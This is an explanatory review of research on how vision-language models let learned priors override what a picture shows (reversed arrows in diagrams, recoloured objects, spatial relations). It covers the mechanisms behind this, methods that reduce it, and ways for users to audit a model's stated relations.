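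The paper describes the same three patterns across 14 models from six families of language model: left and right are grounded, above and below follow a prior, and depth is reversed. Its detailed results are less uniform. Three models scored between 47% and 50% on left and right, so they weren't grounded even there. On depth, 13 of the 14 scored below 50%, but with only 153 questions, a score as low as about 42% could be chance. Six models were clearly below that. Qwen3-VL 8B had the lowest score on depth, at 22.4%, and the highest on above and below, at 94.6%. If the picture contributes almost nothing to its above and below score, the names alone must be enough to answer nearly all of those questions, so that score may reflect the choice of questions as much as the model.

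On simpler pictures, photographs of one object on or under another, Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 99.5% with the right photograph and 47.6% with the wrong one. So the same model can use the picture for a vertical relation in one test and ignore it in another. Testing the model with a blank or mismatched picture can show whether it is using the picture, which a probe can't do.

### How a prior reaches the answer

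The most detailed account of a conflict between a picture and a prior concerns colours. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) asked five models two questions about each of 469 pictures of familiar things in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. One question was about the picture ("What color is this strawberry here?") and the other was about the prior ("What color is a strawberry usually?").

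The models did well on the first question, and their accuracy was at most 7.3 points lower on the recoloured pictures than on ordinary ones. On the second question, models that scored 92% to 96% with an ordinary picture scored only 18% to 56% with a recoloured one, because they often gave the colour in the picture, which is the opposite of a prior-following error.

Lietzow and colleagues looked for the parts of the model that determine which of the two colours it answers. They kept only the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, with "blue" for the question with "here" and "red" for the one with "usually". They then worked in three steps.

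1. They ran the model on the same picture with each question and saved the output of every component at the last position of the input, where the model produces its answer.
2. They copied one component's output from one run into the other and measured how far the answer moved.
3. They switched off the components that had moved it most.

The measure in the second step uses the difference between the model's scores for the two colours, Δ = score(red) − score(blue). The effect of copying a component is

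R = (Δ after copying − Δ before copying) / (Δ in the run it came from − Δ before copying)

Suppose Δ is 4 in the "usually" run, so the model answers red, and −6 in the "here" run, so it answers blue. If copying one component from the "here" run into the "usually" run lowers Δ from 4 to −1, the model's answer changes from red to blue. Then R = (−1 − 4)/(−6 − 4) = 0.5, so that component alone accounts for half of the difference in Δ between the runs.

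The components with the largest effects were attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information from one position in the input to another. Only 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads had a strong effect in either direction, and most of these were in the second half of the network. Some changed where the model got its information. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, for example, they shifted attention from the image to the text when the question asked for the usual colour. A few heads near the end of the network pushed the output directly toward a particular colour word.

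Lietzow and colleagues then switched off all the heads that had promoted the answer of the run they came from.

| Model | "Usually" answers that changed to the pictured colour | "Here" answers that changed to the usual colour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 88.7% | 1.7% |

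Without these heads, the models mostly lost the ability to give the usual colour but could still report the colour they were shown. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models follow the picture by default, and that the prior can override it only through a small set of heads.

The asymmetry depends partly on how the researchers chose the heads. The two runs used the same picture but different questions, so the method favours heads that respond to the question. When the researchers instead kept the question and changed the picture, they found a strongly overlapping set of heads, and switching those off changed between 1.8% and 40.6% of the "here" answers. That is still less than for "usually", but the route from picture to answer looks less robust than the table suggests.

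The heads aren't specific to colour. On pictures of other oddities, such as a snowplow clearing sand, the method found most of the same heads. Switching them off changed 38% to 59% of the answers that relied on the prior and 4% to 14% of those that relied on the picture. Each model had only 17 to 33 usable pictures, and for LLaVA-NeXT the difference could have been due to chance.

The same heads may insert "Elephant inherits from Mammal" when the drawn arrow is reversed, but this is an inference that the study supports only indirectly. Lietzow and colleagues asked for the prior, whereas Cheng and colleagues told their models to ignore it. Lietzow and colleagues also kept only the pictures that a model had answered correctly both ways, so they never examined a model that wrongly gave the usual answer when asked about the picture. A colour also fills many patches, while an arrowhead may occupy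 part of one, so its signal may be too weak for following the picture by default to help much.

A direct test would be to switch off the same heads while a model answers questions about reversed class diagrams. If the heads cause the error, accuracy should rise on the reversed diagrams and stay the same on lettered ones, where there is no prior to remove.

### Correct edges, wrong paths

A model can also use each relation correctly on its own but answer wrongly when a question needs several at once. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) asked four models to find the lowest-cost path through a network. They presented each edge as a card that stated its start, end and cost in writing, instead of drawing it as an arrow.

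When shown one card at a time, all four models read every field correctly on 16,000 cards. They found the right path at least 94% of the time when shown four cards together, but only 13.25% to 42.5% of the time when shown 16. The right path always had three edges, so the larger networks added only irrelevant cards. The researchers report the same gap in a stricter version that also tested single cards within the full picture, where they are harder to read than alone.

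Dai and colleagues used probes and activation patching on a related task, in which a model had to choose a set of cards that met several conditions. With eight cards, probes could partly identify the cards in the solution, even though the models usually chose a wrong set. For the patching, they made one wrong card look attractive and collected 99 four-card cases in which this misled Qwen2.5-VL 3B. They then replaced the hidden states of the whole prompt with those from the original picture.

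Replacing the states after the first layer corrected 96% of the errors, which is unsurprising because it is almost the same as showing the model the original picture. Replacing them about two thirds of the way through the network still corrected 88%, but doing so three layers later corrected only 3%, apparently because the model had already taken the information it needed from the prompt. States from an unrelated picture corrected almost no errors at any of these points.

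Poor vision can't be the only cause of the wrong paths. When Dai and colleagues gave the models the 16 edges as text, Gemma 3 12B improved from 40.5% to 71.25%, but Qwen2.5-VL 7B gained only three points and Qwen2.5-VL 3B fell from 39% to 27.75%.

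## Methods that make models follow the picture

A model can get a relation wrong because it can't make out the mark, because a prior outweighs the mark, or because it fails to combine links it has read correctly. A method that addresses one cause may not help with the others. Anyone can change the prompt and the attached pictures. People who run a downloadable model can also change how it processes the picture, or train it further.

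### Listing the links before the question

In question-blind extraction, the model lists everything in a diagram, including every link, before it receives a question. Then a model, often the same one, answers from the list without the picture. This might weaken the prior, because the model makes the list without seeing a question like "Does Elephant inherit from Mammal?", which suggests a particular link. But the names are still in the picture, so the model can write the usual relation into its list.

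An invented link then affects every answer that depends on it. Suppose a food web has four arrows, each running from the eaten to the eater:

- grass → rabbit
- grass → mouse
- rabbit → fox
- mouse → owl

The model lists all four but adds mouse → fox, because foxes usually eat mice.

| Question | Answer from the picture | Answer from the list |
|---|---|---|
| What eats mice? | Owl | Owl and fox |
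| How many food chains are there? | 2 | 3 |
| What can the fox eat if the rabbits disappear? | Nothing in this web | Mice |
| What eats rabbits? | Fox | Fox |

The second step reasons correctly every time. It can't detect the invented link because it has no picture to compare with the list.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*When Can Text Replace Vision?*, 2026) tested the method on 240 public flowcharts, with three questions about each. Most questions ask which boxes come directly before or after a given box, what relation links two boxes, or how many arrows are on the shortest route between them. Qwen3.5-122B, a downloadable model, did both steps with extended reasoning turned off. The researchers also gave it correct lists taken from the flowcharts' source files.

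| Boxes in the flowchart | Correct answers from the model's own list | Correct answers from the correct list |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 55.8% | 94.6% |
| 11 to 20 | 20.0% | 85.2% |
| 21 to 40 | 0.0% | 85.2% |
| All | 22.8% | 87.1% |

When it answered directly from the picture, the model scored between 27.2% and 28.8%, depending on how one counts 11 unusable responses. Extracting lists first therefore lowered its score slightly. A smaller model that answered from the same lists scored 21.8%, so using it for the second step didn't help.

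The 87.1% is too high a target for a model that has only the picture. For 124 questions, the expected answer was "connectedTo", a label from the source files that at least some of the pictures don't show. The model answered 123 of these questions correctly with the correct lists and none with the other methods. Without these questions, it scores 84.6% with the correct lists, 27.5% with its own lists and 33% to 35% with the picture, so most of the gap remains.

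One insurance flowchart with eight boxes has arrows in both directions between "Underwriting" and "Legal Review of Claims". The model listed the whole flowchart as a single chain, with an arrow from Legal Review to Underwriting but none back. Someone using the list to find what Underwriting leads to would miss Legal Review. The model also put the label "processes" on three arrows, although the flowchart has it on only one. The model may have expected a simple sequence, which is a prior about flowcharts rather than insurance.

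Zhang and colleagues reversed one link in each of a set of correct lists. The model then gave the original answer only 3.5% of the time when the question depended on that link, compared with 92.4% when it didn't, so the second step does use its list. But labels like "Underwriting" and "Loss Prevention" suggest no obvious order. The model might follow a list less closely if the list contradicted common knowledge, for example by having Mammal inherit from Elephant.

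Extraction can also fail because the model's lists are cut off or badly formatted. This was largely why the lists led to only 27.3% correct answers on program flowcharts that the researchers generated. Retrying the invalid lists with a higher length limit, and repairing their format where necessary, raised this to 99.5%, about the same as answering from the picture. On the public flowcharts, the same procedure made nearly every list valid but raised accuracy only to 23.5%. Checking that a list is complete is therefore useful but does not ensure that the list is correct.

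### Adding an edge map

If the model has trouble seeing the lines, a clearer picture may help. *EdgeFlow* (Dou, Hassani and Wei, 2026) pairs each flowchart with an edge map, a second image that shows only outlines. An ordinary program makes the map using Canny edge detection, which smooths the image, finds places where the brightness changes sharply, thins these to narrow lines, and drops faint lines that don't connect to stronger ones. This removes colours and fills but keeps connecting lines and arrowheads. The model then uses both images to write the flowchart in Mermaid, the text format that ChartArena also uses.

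Dou and colleagues tested this on 52 flowcharts from Huawei's technical requirements, many of them noisy. The table gives F1 scores. A path is a complete route from a start box to an end box.

| Items compared | Qwen3-VL-32B alone | With edge map | Qwen3.5-35B alone | With edge map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 63.8 | 81.2 | 58.2 | 66.0 |
| Links | 48.9 | 65.9 | 36.3 | 46.3 |
| Paths | 18.3 | 29.4 | 21.1 | 25.1 |

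For Qwen3-VL-32B, the links improved on 45 flowcharts, stayed the same on one and got worse on six. Dou and colleagues report that the model was already doing well on those six. On 40 clean synthetic flowcharts, its score for links rose only from 88.9 to 90.4, and Qwen3.5-35B's fell slightly. The edge map is therefore most worth trying on poor scans. Even with the map, most paths on those scans were wrong, because a path counts as wrong if it has one incorrect label or missing link.

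The edge detector's settings matter a great deal for some models. Dou and colleagues tried six settings per model on the same 52 flowcharts they used for the final comparison, and kept the best. All six helped Qwen3-VL-32B, but five of them lowered Qwen3.5-35B's score for links from 36.3 with no edge map to between 19.6 and 34.0.

It's also unclear how much the edge map helped with the arrows themselves. A link counts as correct only if the labels at both ends match exactly, and the labels improved about as much as the links did. If label errors were spread evenly, both ends of a link would be right about 41% of the time without the edge map (0.638²) and 66% with it. Better labels could therefore explain the whole improvement in links. In one example, Qwen3-VL-32B recovered a long arrow back to the start of a loop that it had missed without the edge map. But the edge map gave the model a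 second image of the flowchart, and a second copy of the original might have helped too.

### Boxes, crops and zoom panels

Making a detail easier to see helps only if the model then uses it. *Seeing What Is Actually There* tests this with PriVE-Bench, which pairs ordinary images with altered versions. Each question has a correct answer and a usual answer, so the researchers can sort responses to the altered images into correct, prior-following and other. The measure is

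prior-following error rate = prior-following responses / all scored responses

GPT-5 answered correctly on 46.7% of the altered images and wrongly followed its prior knowledge on 51.3%. The other 2.0% of answers were unclear or off-target. The prompts mentioned what is usually true of the object before asking about the picture, so the rate of prior-following errors may be higher than in ordinary use.

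Most of the benchmark doesn't test relations:

| Domain | What the researchers alter | Does it involve a relation? |
|---|---|---|
| Object existence | They remove an expected part | No |
| Counting | They change the number of things or parts | No |
| Common objects | They change a usual feature, such as colour | No |
| Fashion | They change the layout of a logo or monogram | Partly, since the layout is an arrangement of parts |
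| Medical | They give a tumour the contrast of a different type of MRI scan | Partly, since the model must compare the tumour with its surroundings |

None of the five domains asks which way an arrow points or how two separate objects are placed.

PriVE-Tools adds views of the altered region. It can draw a box or a contour around the region, crop the image to it, or add an enlarged panel beside the full image. Contours are available for only some domains, so the main comparison uses crops and enlarged panels.

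The two commercial models improved. Zoom panels raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 11.8 points and lowered its prior-following error rate by 10.6 points, while crops raised GPT-5's accuracy by 4.5 points. For the six open models, even the better of the two views changed accuracy by −5.7 to +0.5 points. A lower rate of prior-following errors did not always mean more correct answers. Crops reduced InternVL3.5-38B's prior-following error rate by 2.8 points, but its accuracy fell by 5.7 points because more of its responses were unclear.

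The two domains closest to relations are fashion and medical images. The extra views brought little or no improvement on fashion. On medical images, zoom panels raised average accuracy by 5.3 points and cut prior-following errors by 10.5 points, so about half of the avoided errors became unclear responses instead of correct ones. The medical task is also hard in itself, since models averaged only 53.4% on the unaltered scans.

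These results may be better than a user can expect, because the researchers knew which region to enlarge. For a relation, the crop also has to include both objects and the whole mark connecting them, such as two boxes, their labels, and the arrow between them.

The researchers also showed models the ordinary and altered images together, which raised average accuracy for seven of the eight models. But when the alteration was a missing part, seven models lost 8 to 35 points with both images. Providing a standard diagram may therefore not help a model detect a missing arrow.

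### Worked examples in the prompt

Worked examples can teach a model to answer from the picture even when the picture is unusual. Wang and colleagues placed up to 32 examples before each question. Each example contained an image, a question and the right answer. The researchers used both ordinary and altered images and balanced the answers so that the model couldn't succeed by copying the most common one.

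The large gains described earlier are for five tasks combined, and the gains for spatial relations are much smaller. In that task, the model chooses whether one object is to the left of, to the right of, in front of, behind, at the top of, or at the bottom of another. The table shows how many points accuracy changed with sixteen examples.

| Qwen3-VL size | Ordinary arrangements | Altered arrangements |
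|---|---|---|
| 4B | −0.9 | +1.2 |
| 8B | +7.8 | −3.4 |
| 32B | −0.2 | +5.2 |
| 235B | +2.9 | +12.3 |

These figures are approximate, because they don't average to the overall gains in the same paper. For the 8B model, they imply an overall gain of about 4 points, but the paper reports 0.2.

The 32B model started at 41.2% on altered arrangements and still got more than half of them wrong after sixteen examples. The same number of examples raised its accuracy on altered leg counts by 32.6 points. Results for other models on spatial relations were mixed. Of the larger models from five families, three gained 3 to 7 points overall and two lost about a point. Four of the five smaller models got worse, by up to 10 points.

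The spatial gains may not all come from overcoming a prior. The ordinary images include no "top" or "bottom" relations, and the benchmark's totals suggest that all 80 altered images show one or the other. If so, a model could do badly on the altered images because it rarely chooses those two answers, and the examples would help by showing that they are sometimes correct. A test with plain coloured shapes also supports this explanation. The shapes have no usual arrangement, yet examples raised the 32B model's accuracy on them by 11.9 points, compared with 3.0 on the realistic images. For counting, the gain was smaller on plain shapes (1.8 points) than on animals (20.7 points).

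Examples help most when they closely match the task. On questions about animals' legs, sixteen examples with animals raised the 32B model's accuracy from 32.1% to 54.4%. Examples of counting plain shapes raised it to 43.5%, about half the gain, while examples about the shapes of traffic signs lowered it to 25.2%.

For a class diagram, the closest equivalent would be a set of other diagrams, some with reversed arrows, paired with correct answers. But Wang and colleagues didn't test arrows, and in Hou and colleagues' experiments, examples didn't help the models that struggled to read arrows.

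### Asking about the two things separately

Wu, Wang and Cai (2025), in *ChainMPQ*, break a question about a relation into smaller ones. Before answering "Does the dog chase a disc?", the model answers five others:

1. Where is the dog?
2. Where is the disc?
3. What is the dog chasing?
4. What is chasing the disc?
5. What is the relationship between the dog and the disc?

ChainMPQ keeps the earlier answers in the prompt. It also strengthens the visual tokens that match the named things and, from the third question onward, steers attention toward the parts of the image that mattered in earlier steps. Because these changes affect the model's internal processing, the full method requires a downloadable model.

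The table shows accuracy on two of the yes/no tests for photographs and generated images described earlier.

| Model | MMRel, alone | MMRel, ChainMPQ | R-Bench, alone | R-Bench, ChainMPQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 65.2% | 71.2% | 76.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 57.6% | 65.1% | 69.3% | 75.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 66.1% | 73.5% | 79.9% | 83.9% |
| InternVL3.5 | 71.4% | 75.2% | 82.3% | 85.1% |

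Qwen2.5-VL's precision and F1 scores on R-Bench imply that it went from accepting about 28% of the false relations to about 22%, while accepting slightly more of the true ones. So the method doesn't seem to have simply made the model answer "no" more often, which could also raise accuracy on these tests.

Users of a commercial model can copy the questions but not the changes to attention. Without the steering between steps, and with only the text of the earlier answers carried forward, LLaVA-1.5 scored 62.1% on MMRel, keeping about half of the full gain. That version still strengthened the parts of the image that matched the named objects, so the questions alone might help less.

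The third and fourth questions could also introduce an error. "What is the dog chasing?" assumes that the dog is chasing something. If it's only standing near the disc, the model may still answer "a disc", and that answer becomes part of the prompt. Zhu and colleagues' experiments with planted relations suggest that a model often won't correct such an error later. A shorter version of ChainMPQ keeps only the location questions and the open question about the relationship. It scored 63.8% on MMRel, compared with 65.2% for the full version, and took 1.5 seconds per question instead of 3.3. It also avoids the leading questions, so it seems a better choice for checking a doubtful relation.

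ChainMPQ did less well on spatial relations than on other kinds. The paper attributes this partly to visual tokens that don't line up with the edges of objects. Some of the test's labels are also doubtful. In one of the paper's examples, the expected answer to whether a man stands on a surfboard is "no" because he is riding it, even though people usually stand up to ride a surfboard.

### Training on unusual relations

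None of these methods gives a model an ability it lacks. Wang and colleagues conclude that adding a missing ability still requires different data, training or model design, but they did not change the models' weights in their own experiments.

Extra training improved arrow reading in the experiments by Yoshida and colleagues and the Hitachi researchers, but the models were tested on the same kind of lettered graph they were trained on. These results don't show whether a trained model would correctly read a reversed arrow between Elephant and Mammal, or an arrow in a food web.

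Teaching a model to follow arrows that contradict its prior would require training diagrams with familiar names and a balance of usual and reversed arrows. If most arrows point the usual way, the model gains little by reading them, as Ahmed and colleagues calculated. If all of them are reversed, it could learn to give the opposite of the usual answer, which would look like success on a test with only reversed diagrams. A convincing test would therefore include both directions. It would also use a different kind of picture from the training set, such as food webs after training on class diagrams.

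### Choosing a method by cause

| Method | The mark is hard to see | A prior outweighs the mark | The model fails to combine links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing the links first | Doesn't help, because the list has the same gaps | Not tested on reversed relations | Can help if the list is correct |
| Edge map | Helps on noisy flowcharts | Not tested | Most whole paths are still wrong |
| Crops and zoom panels | Can help if they show the right region | Helped two commercial models, but not most open ones | Not tested |
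| Worked examples | Little reason to expect help | Help large models with counts, less with position | Not tested |
| ChainMPQ | May help by directing attention | Fewer false relations accepted, but the cause is unclear | Not tested |
| Training on random graphs | Improves arrow reading on similar graphs | Not tested | Not tested |

When a model reads diagrams labeled with letters well but fails on those labeled with names, a clearer picture is unlikely to be enough. In earlier tests, simple warnings left most of the gap between the two, so hiding the names is a better first step if the question still makes sense without them. If the names have to stay, worked examples are an alternative, particularly with a large model.

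If the model also fails on lettered diagrams, it makes sense to improve the image before trying to counter a prior. Enlarging the diagram is the easiest change, and an edge map may help if the diagram is a poor scan. If a photograph is sideways, the first step is to turn it upright.

Even with correct lists of links, Qwen3.5-122B got only 66.7% of the shortest-route questions right. An ordinary program can combine the links in a correct list without making such mistakes, so the model only needs to produce the list. The user still has to check the list against the picture, because the program will also follow any invented links.

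## Deciding when to rely on a stated relation

Checking every relation against the picture leaves little benefit from using a model, so users need to know which answers to check. The choice depends partly on whether following a prior is a mistake.

### The case for following the prior

When a model reads an arrow in a diagram as reversed, there is a good argument against relying on that reading. Arrowheads are small, models misread them, and most arrows run the usual way, so a misreading may be more likely than an unusual diagram.

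Bayes' rule puts a number on this. Suppose 95% of arrows run the usual way and a model reads any arrow correctly 80% of the time. The chance that an arrow is usual, given that the model has read it as reversed, is

P(usual | read as reversed) = (0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 0.19 / 0.23 ≈ 0.83

The first product is the share of arrows that point the usual way but are misread, and the second is the share that are reversed and read correctly. In 1,000 diagrams, the model would read 230 arrows as reversed, but 190 of those would point the usual way. The model should therefore still answer with the usual direction when it reads an arrow as reversed.

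If the model reads 99% of arrows correctly, the answer changes:

(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.0095 / 0.059 ≈ 0.16

Now the model should trust its reading. It should switch to doing so once its reading accuracy passes the share of usual arrows, which is 95% here. Dan makes the same argument for relying on visual cues. Most of the cues in CueClash are usually right, so a model that relies on them "would be behaving sensibly" with natural images.

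If this is what models are doing, they should not override arrows they read well. Qwen3-VL-32B read 98.64% of inheritance arrows correctly between lettered boxes, but only about half of the reversed ones between familiar names. With a 95% prior that an arrow runs the usual way, a reading of "reversed" would be wrong only about 21% of the time, so the model should have trusted it. The defence could still hold with a stronger prior. If more than 98.64% of real inheritance arrows run the usual way, which is plausible for elephants and mammals, overriding the reading is the better choice.

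Dan's photographs don't settle this either. In one task, models decide which of two objects is closer to a third, and the object that looks closer in the flat picture is the right answer 80.2% of the time. GPT-5.5's answers correlated with this cue at 0.79, while the correct answers correlated with it at only 0.60. Dan concludes that the models rely on the cue too much. But a model with no better evidence should follow an 80% cue every time, which would give a correlation of 1. The result shows that GPT-5.5's errors tend to follow the cue, but not that relying on it was a mistake.

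### Why the defence fails the user

The defence assumes that the user wants the most probable answer about the world, but someone who asks what a picture shows usually already knows general facts, such as that elephants are mammals.

If a model reads arrows with 80% accuracy, "usual" is the answer most likely to be correct, whichever way it reads the arrow. A model that always gives the likeliest answer would therefore say "usual" for all 1,000 diagrams. It would be correct on 950 but find none of the 50 reversed arrows. A model that reported its readings would be correct on only 800, but a user who checked the 230 arrows it reported as reversed would find 40 of the 50. That is about six checks for each reversed arrow found, compared with 20 if the user checked diagrams at random.

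The 95% may also be wrong for the pictures that people ask about. A programmer opens a class diagram because the software doesn't behave as expected, and a doctor orders a scan because something seems wrong with the patient. If 20% of these diagrams are reversed, the prior is no more accurate than the reading of a model with 80% reading accuracy. If half are reversed, a reading of "reversed" is right 80% of the time. The model usually lacks the information to determine which rate applies, and in earlier experiments, warnings that a picture might be unusual helped only a little.

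### What an average score hides

If 5% of diagrams conflict with the prior, a model's overall accuracy is

0.95 × accuracy on conforming diagrams + 0.05 × accuracy on conflicting diagrams

The table applies this to results from Cheng and colleagues and to an imaginary model that never looks at the picture.

| Model | Conforming | Conflicting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks | 100% | 0% | 95.00% |
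| GPT-5.4 Mini | 97.95% | 87.95% | 97.45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.73% | 91.10% | 90.75% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, inheritance only | 99.48% | 49.65% | 96.99% |

GPT-5.4 Mini's ten-point conflict gap lowers its overall score by only half a point. GPT-5.4 has no gap, but it comes last, below the model that ignores the image. The Qwen row covers one relation at one image size, so it isn't a fair comparison with the GPT models, but it shows that a model can miss half of the reversed arrows and still score 97%.

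Average scores on photographs hide the same kind of fault. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 90.3% of Dan's questions about which object is closer. But on the 119 photographs where a cue in the flat image points to the wrong object, it followed that cue 48% of the time, and those photographs account for nearly all its errors.

### An audit with the user's own pictures

A published conflict gap applies to the pictures in the benchmark used to measure it. To find out how a model does on other pictures, a user can run a small version of the same experiment on them.

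1. Collect pictures from the actual work, and write down the correct relations by hand. Send them at the size and settings that the work will use, because developers may shrink large images. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, a page in its documentation for Claude, an image of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels becomes 2,576 by 1,449 for Claude 4.7 and later models and 1,456 by 819 for the others. An arrowhead 12 pixels wide would shrink to about 8 pixels or 5. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's "low" detail setting fits the image within 512 by 512 pixels, which would leave less than 2.

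2. Make a conforming, a conflicting and a prior-free version of each picture. With a diagram's source file, this means reversing one arrow for the conflicting version and replacing the names with letters for the prior-free one. The same program should draw all three, with the boxes in the same places. Mirroring can produce conflicting versions of photographs that contain no text.

3. Ask about both directions of each relation, and offer "not shown" as an answer every time. Include some copies with the relation deleted, so that "not shown" is sometimes right.

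4. Repeat the questions with a blank image.

5. Sort the responses into correct, prior-following and other. If a model says that Elephant inherits from Mammal and denies the reverse, it has followed the prior. If it says yes to both, it may just tend to agree, and the response belongs under "other".

*Seeing What Is Actually There* describes two practices that are useful for the last step. It excludes failed requests from the totals instead of counting them as wrong. For free-form answers, it uses a language model to compare each response with a written description of the correct and prior-following answers. This language model isn't shown the image, so it can't misread it as the tested model might.

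Accuracy on the conforming images also shows whether a model can answer the questions at all. In that benchmark, GPT-5 was right on 78.3% of these images and Claude Sonnet 4 on 70.7%, so each model missed more than a fifth of the questions even when the prior pointed to the right answer.

Suppose an audit of 60 diagrams gives these results:

| Version | Correct | Opposite direction | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
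| Conforming | 57 | 1 | 2 |
| Conflicting | 42 | 15 | 3 |
| Prior-free | 54 | 3 | 3 |

The conflict gap is 15 diagrams out of 60, or 25 percentage points. All 15 reversed answers on the conflicting diagrams match the prior. But the model also reversed the direction on three lettered diagrams, where no prior applied, so the names probably account for about 12 of the 15.

For the blank images, "not shown" is the correct answer, and any other answer is an invented relation. Even a perfect score on these images would not show that the model's stated relations are reliable, because it may still contradict an arrow when the image contains one.

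### How many pictures are enough

A model can make no errors on a small test set and still have an error rate of several percent. If a model makes prior-following errors on a share p of conflicting pictures, the chance of seeing none in n such pictures is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 10% and n = 30, this is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. So 30 correct answers in a row make an error rate above 10% unlikely, but a model with a 5% error rate would still produce such a run 21% of the time.

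Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 5% gives the number of conflicting pictures a model must get through without an error:

| To rule out an error rate above | Conflicting pictures, no errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

If a model makes no errors on n statements, the upper limit on its error rate is roughly 3/n. To test whether models assume that a higher object is farther away, Dan put some objects in his benchmark on pedestals, which made that cue wrong for 16 statements. Two models got all 16 right, but the 95% interval for each model's accuracy still runs from 79% to 100%.

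The pictures also have to differ from one another, because thirty answers about one diagram measure how consistently the model answers questions about that diagram. If only 5% of an archive conflicts with the prior, a user would need to check about 600 diagrams to find 30 conflicting ones, so it is easier to make them.

When errors do appear, the estimated error rate is still rough. In the imaginary audit, prior-following errors occurred on 15 of the conflicting diagrams, or 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 16% to 37%.

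### What developers' documentation covers

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish their models' limits with images. Anthropic describes Claude's coordinates and localization as approximate, and warns of mistakes with images that are low-quality, rotated or under 200 pixels. It tells users to verify Claude's interpretations and not to rely on it without human oversight for tasks that need perfect precision. OpenAI also lists rotated images, and tasks that need precise localization, such as reading chess positions. Both companies advise against using their models to interpret CT scans, and the earlier experiments found errors about organ positions in these scans.

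OpenAI notes in its list that its models may struggle when meaning depends on whether lines are solid, dashed or dotted. In UML diagrams, line style is part of what distinguishes inheritance from dependency, so a model could get the direction right but name the wrong relation.

Neither list mentions that a model may give the usual relation instead of the one in the picture, though OpenAI does warn generally of incorrect descriptions. The specific warnings about image quality wouldn't cover a sharp, upright class diagram with one reversed arrow, so using clear images is worthwhile but doesn't replace the audit.

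### Which single answers to check by eye

How far to trust an answer depends on why the user is asking. Suppose a model has GPT-5.4 Mini's accuracy and all its errors give the opposite direction. If 5% of the diagrams are reversed, about 0.6% of its answers giving the usual direction are wrong. If half are reversed, that rises to 11%, or to 34% with Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on inheritance. An answer that matches expectations is safe in routine work, but much less so when someone already suspects a fault. It needs checking by eye if a reversed relation would change what the user does next.

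A relation shown by a long line with other lines nearby also needs checking, whatever names are in the boxes. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, asked models to follow a wire from a circuit board to its endpoint and list the coloured dots along it. The wires never crossed or overlapped. Gemini 3 Flash got 76.7% of the lists right, GPT-5.4 51.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 12.5%. In 40% to 54% of the errors, the model started on the right wire, then jumped to a neighbouring one and followed it from there.

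In a second test, Hong and colleagues used a single spiral line and wound it more tightly without changing its length. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 20.3%, while people's fell from 100% to 98.6%. Doubling the resolution didn't help much. The scoring is strict, because one missing dot makes the whole list wrong, whereas someone reading a flowchart only needs the box at the end of the line. But a model that jumps to a neighbouring line will reach the wrong box, and the reader couldn't tell from the answer.

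### Covering the arrow

When an arrow in a picture shows the relation, a user can test the model's answer by covering the arrow with a patch of background colour and asking again, with "not shown" as an option. If the model still gives the same relation, its answer probably didn't depend on the arrow. The user can also cover an unimportant part of another copy of the picture to check whether the patch itself changes the answer. If the answer changes only when the arrow is covered, the model was using the arrow, although it could still have got the direction wrong.

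Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, ran a similar test on a large scale. For each question, software found the object that the question was about and blurred it. Zhang then measured how far this shifted the probabilities that the model gave to its possible next words:

sensitivity = KL(probabilities with the original image ‖ probabilities with the blurred image)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Across six downloadable models and three benchmarks, 40% to 97% of the questions scored below 0.05, meaning the blur had almost no effect. In a test of Qwen3-VL 8B, blurring the whole image left only about 6% of questions below 0.05, so the model was using the pictures in general.

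An answer that stays the same after blurring can still be correct, because the rest of the picture may contain enough evidence or the software may have blurred the wrong thing. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL 8B made errors on 10.5% of the questions least affected by the blur and none of those most affected. On another, the pattern reversed, with errors on 15% of the least affected questions and 25% of the most affected. The test suits arrows better than most objects because nothing else in a diagram should show which way an arrow points.

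### Asking again, or asking another model

Repeating a question shows how stable an answer is. In *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes*, Ling, Li and colleagues (2026) collected eight answers to each question about the altered images in CDH-Bench. One image shows a chair floating above a coffee table. About seven in eight answers wrongly put the chair on the floor, with invented details such as legs resting on a rug, and the rest were right.

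Ling and colleagues measure this with "prior-lock@k", the chance that k answers all follow the prior. If p of n collected answers follow it, the chance that k answers drawn from them all do is

C(p, k) / C(n, k)

where C(p, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from p. For seven out of eight and k = 4, this is 35/70, or one half. A user who drew four of the eight answers would see four identical wrong ones half the time, and three wrong and one right the other half. Taking the majority would always give the wrong answer. A single dissenting answer is therefore a reason to look at the picture, not an outlier to discard.

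Repeating a question doesn't expose every error, because a strong prior can lead a model to give the same wrong answer each time. Going from one answer to eight lowered prior-lock by 14 to 18 points in the three models tested. Qwen3-VL 8B followed the prior on 37% of these questions when it answered once, so a drop of that size would leave about a fifth on which all eight answers were the usual one. Ganesh and Shokri (2026) similarly conclude in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that methods for detecting hallucinations in text models detect consistency instead of correctness.

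Ling and colleagues also found that the right answer was often among the eight answers, and they infer that the models had seen the evidence. This support is weaker than it seems, because random guessing among four options would produce the right answer at least once in eight tries 90% of the time.

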